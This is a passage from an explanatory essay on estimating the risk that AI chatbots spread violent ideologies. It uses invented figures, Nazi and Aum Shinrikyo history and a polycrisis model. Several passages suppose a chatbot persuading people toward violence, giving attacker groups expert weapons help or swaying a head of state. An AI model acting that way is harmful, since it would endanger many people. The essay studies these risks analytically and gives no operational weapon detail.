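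The number of believers matters much less on this route than the chance that a group gets such a weapon and manages to use it, because a handful of people can carry out an attack. Suppose the 5,000 attackers formed 500 groups of ten, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The chance that at least one group succeeded would be about 0.05%. If expert help from AI raised each group's chance to 1 in 10,000, the total would rise to about 5%. These chances are invented, but they show how practical help could raise the risk a hundredfold without converting anyone, whether the groups followed a new doctrine or an old one.

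### A third of the vote and a few politicians

A movement that controls a state can order soldiers and officials to kill and punish those who refuse, so it needs far fewer willing killers than a movement that doesn't. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933* describes how the Nazi Party gained this control without ever winning a majority in a free election.

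The Nazi Party had about 55,000 members when it tried to seize power by force in 1923 and failed. In 1928, a prosperous year, it won 2.6% of the national vote. After the Great Depression reached Germany, its share rose to 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932, then fell to 33% that November. Its membership had grown to 806,294 by the end of 1931, a little over 1% of the population. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservative politicians persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint him. They wanted to use the Nazis' popularity and were confident they could control him. By July the Nazis had made every other party illegal.

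The worked example has about six times as many believers as the Nazi Party had members in 1931. Scattered around the world, they could not take over any country. If they all lived in one country of 65 million people, they would be about 8% of the population, and parties of that size usually stay out of power. Hardly any would need to be violent at first, so the input that mattered most in the earlier calculation matters much less here. An estimate for this route would need other inputs, such as how many believers vote in the same country, how likely a severe crisis is there, and whether its politicians would make a deal with an extremist movement.

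AI might also affect the deal itself. In Germany, the final decision depended on a reluctant president, whose mind was changed by people he already trusted. Experiments on chatbot persuasion measure only the average effect across thousands of strangers, so they are weak evidence about whether a chatbot could influence a particular head of state.

### Why multiplying averages can mislead

People are probably more likely to act on the doctrine in the same countries where they are more likely to adopt it. The worked example ignores this because it multiplies the average chance of adopting the doctrine by the average chance of acting on it. Suppose half of the 5 million long conversations take place in a peaceful country and half in a country close to civil war.

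| | Peaceful country | Country close to civil war | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who adopt the doctrine | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Adopters who act, per 10,000 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Attackers, without recruitment | 2.5 | 902.5 | — |

The averages are the same as in the original example, which gave 500 attackers, but the two countries together have 905. Almost all of them are in the country close to civil war, where each is also likely to do more harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their models, which do not account for more people attempting attacks when success is more likely.

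Uncertainty about the reproduction number causes an even larger error. If it is equally likely to be 0.81 or 0.99, recruitment multiplies the number of adopters by either about 5 or 100, an average of about 53. Calculating from the average reproduction number, 0.9, gives only 10.

Averages are also a poor guide when a few disasters account for most of the deaths, as they do with atrocities. If 999 out of 1,000 doctrines led to no deaths and one led to 10 million, the average would be 10,000 deaths per doctrine, but no doctrine would come close to that figure. Someone who studied 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of finding no deaths. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk in such cases, and advise modelling the extreme outcomes separately.

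Opponents' reactions can lower the estimate. The 5,000 attackers would not all strike on the same day. After the first few attacks, the company would probably change or withdraw the chatbot, the police would look for its most devoted users, and other movements would compete for the same recruits. Japanese police, for example, arrested more than 200 key members of Aum Shinrikyo in the weeks after the Tokyo attack. If such responses lowered the reproduction number from 0.9 to 0.8, the final number of believers would fall by half.

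Such responses can fail or come too late. The sect attacked Tokyo when it did because it had learned that the police planned to raid its buildings. Several German states banned the Nazi Party in 1922, and Bavaria dissolved it after the failed coup but lifted the ban in 1925. In 1932, a new chancellor ended a national ban on the Nazis' paramilitary force in return for the party's support. An assessor cannot treat a society's ability to defend itself as a fixed number, because it depends partly on whether its leaders want to defend it.

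### Counting converts as killers, and quiet years as proof

The easiest way to exaggerate the risk is to assume that people who are persuaded will also act. An assessor might read that a chatbot moved opinion by 10 points and conclude that it would get 10% of its listeners to attack. With 5 million long conversations, the assessor would estimate 500,000 attackers instead of 500.

Treating the two as the same can also hide a danger. If a million people in a country already think violence is justified and 1 in 1,000 of them acts, there are 1,000 attackers. A chatbot that persuaded nobody new but raised that share to 2 in 1,000 would double the number of attackers to 2,000. An assessor who looked only for converts would find none and conclude that the chatbot was harmless.

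No AI-made ideology has caused a catastrophe, but ChatGPT has been available for only four years, which is too short a time to show that such ideologies are safe. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of four years without one would be 96%. At a risk of 10% a year, it would still be about 66%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against an extremely high risk but very weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year. We can also infer little from them about future models, which may be more persuasive or have far more users.

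Dangerous movements have looked harmless shortly before they became deadly. By the spring of 1994, Aum Shinrikyo had attempted several biological attacks, with no known injuries. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that these failures did not deter the group. That June, it killed seven people by other means. After the Nazis' election losses in November 1932, many observers thought the party was finished, but Hitler became chancellor less than three months later.

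A past disaster does not prove that another will follow. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, but they were wrong. Long periods without an attack are also evidence about the risk. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk of one can have been.

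### Ideology as a risk factor

So far, the estimate has counted only deaths that believers cause directly, but an ideology might do more harm by making other crises worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how the harms of AI in general could combine in a polycrisis, where several crises interact and do more damage than they would have done separately. Bales argues that AI could cause cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons, unemployment, inequality and other harms, and that their interaction could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is a much higher threshold than 10 million deaths.

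In this model, some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. High unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that leaves a government less able to act. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can pay to protect themselves, which gives them less reason to solve the problem. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. The effects can also reinforce themselves. If disinformation damaged the economy, for example, more people might lose their jobs, become alienated and believe further disinformation.

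Bales does not include ideology among these harms, but the model extends to it fairly naturally. A doctrine could give people who had lost their jobs an enemy to blame, or teach them to distrust every official source. In a pandemic, for example, believers who refused vaccines could add to the death toll without attacking anyone. The quantity to estimate is then

added risk = chance of the crisis × (chance that it becomes a catastrophe with the ideology − chance without it)

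Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade. If the pandemic happens, it has a 10% chance of killing at least 10 million people without the ideology and an 11% chance with it. The ideology therefore adds 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to the risk of a pandemic that deadly over the decade. The number of believers who refuse to cooperate matters more than the share who turn violent, so even a peaceful doctrine could be dangerous if it had millions of followers.

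The history of the largest atrocities fits this view better than one in which the chain of events begins with a text. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% to 37% in about four years. Their basic doctrine had hardly changed, so the main cause was the collapse of the economy. Once in power, they used a political crisis to create a dictatorship. In Rwanda, hate radio added to the killing, but it did so during a war and with militias already in place.

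But Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. One crisis can also reduce the harm from another, as when a serious accident leads to stricter regulation. Almost any social problem could count as a risk factor, and the model gives little reason to worry more about ideology than about unemployment. The model is also hard to test, because many things change at once in a crisis.

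When causes interact, it is also difficult to say how many deaths each one caused. Suppose an epidemic alone would kill 1 million people and a violent ideology alone would also kill 1 million, but together they kill 3 million. Removing either one would have prevented 2 million deaths. Each figure is a correct counterfactual effect, but adding them gives 4 million deaths when only 3 million people died.
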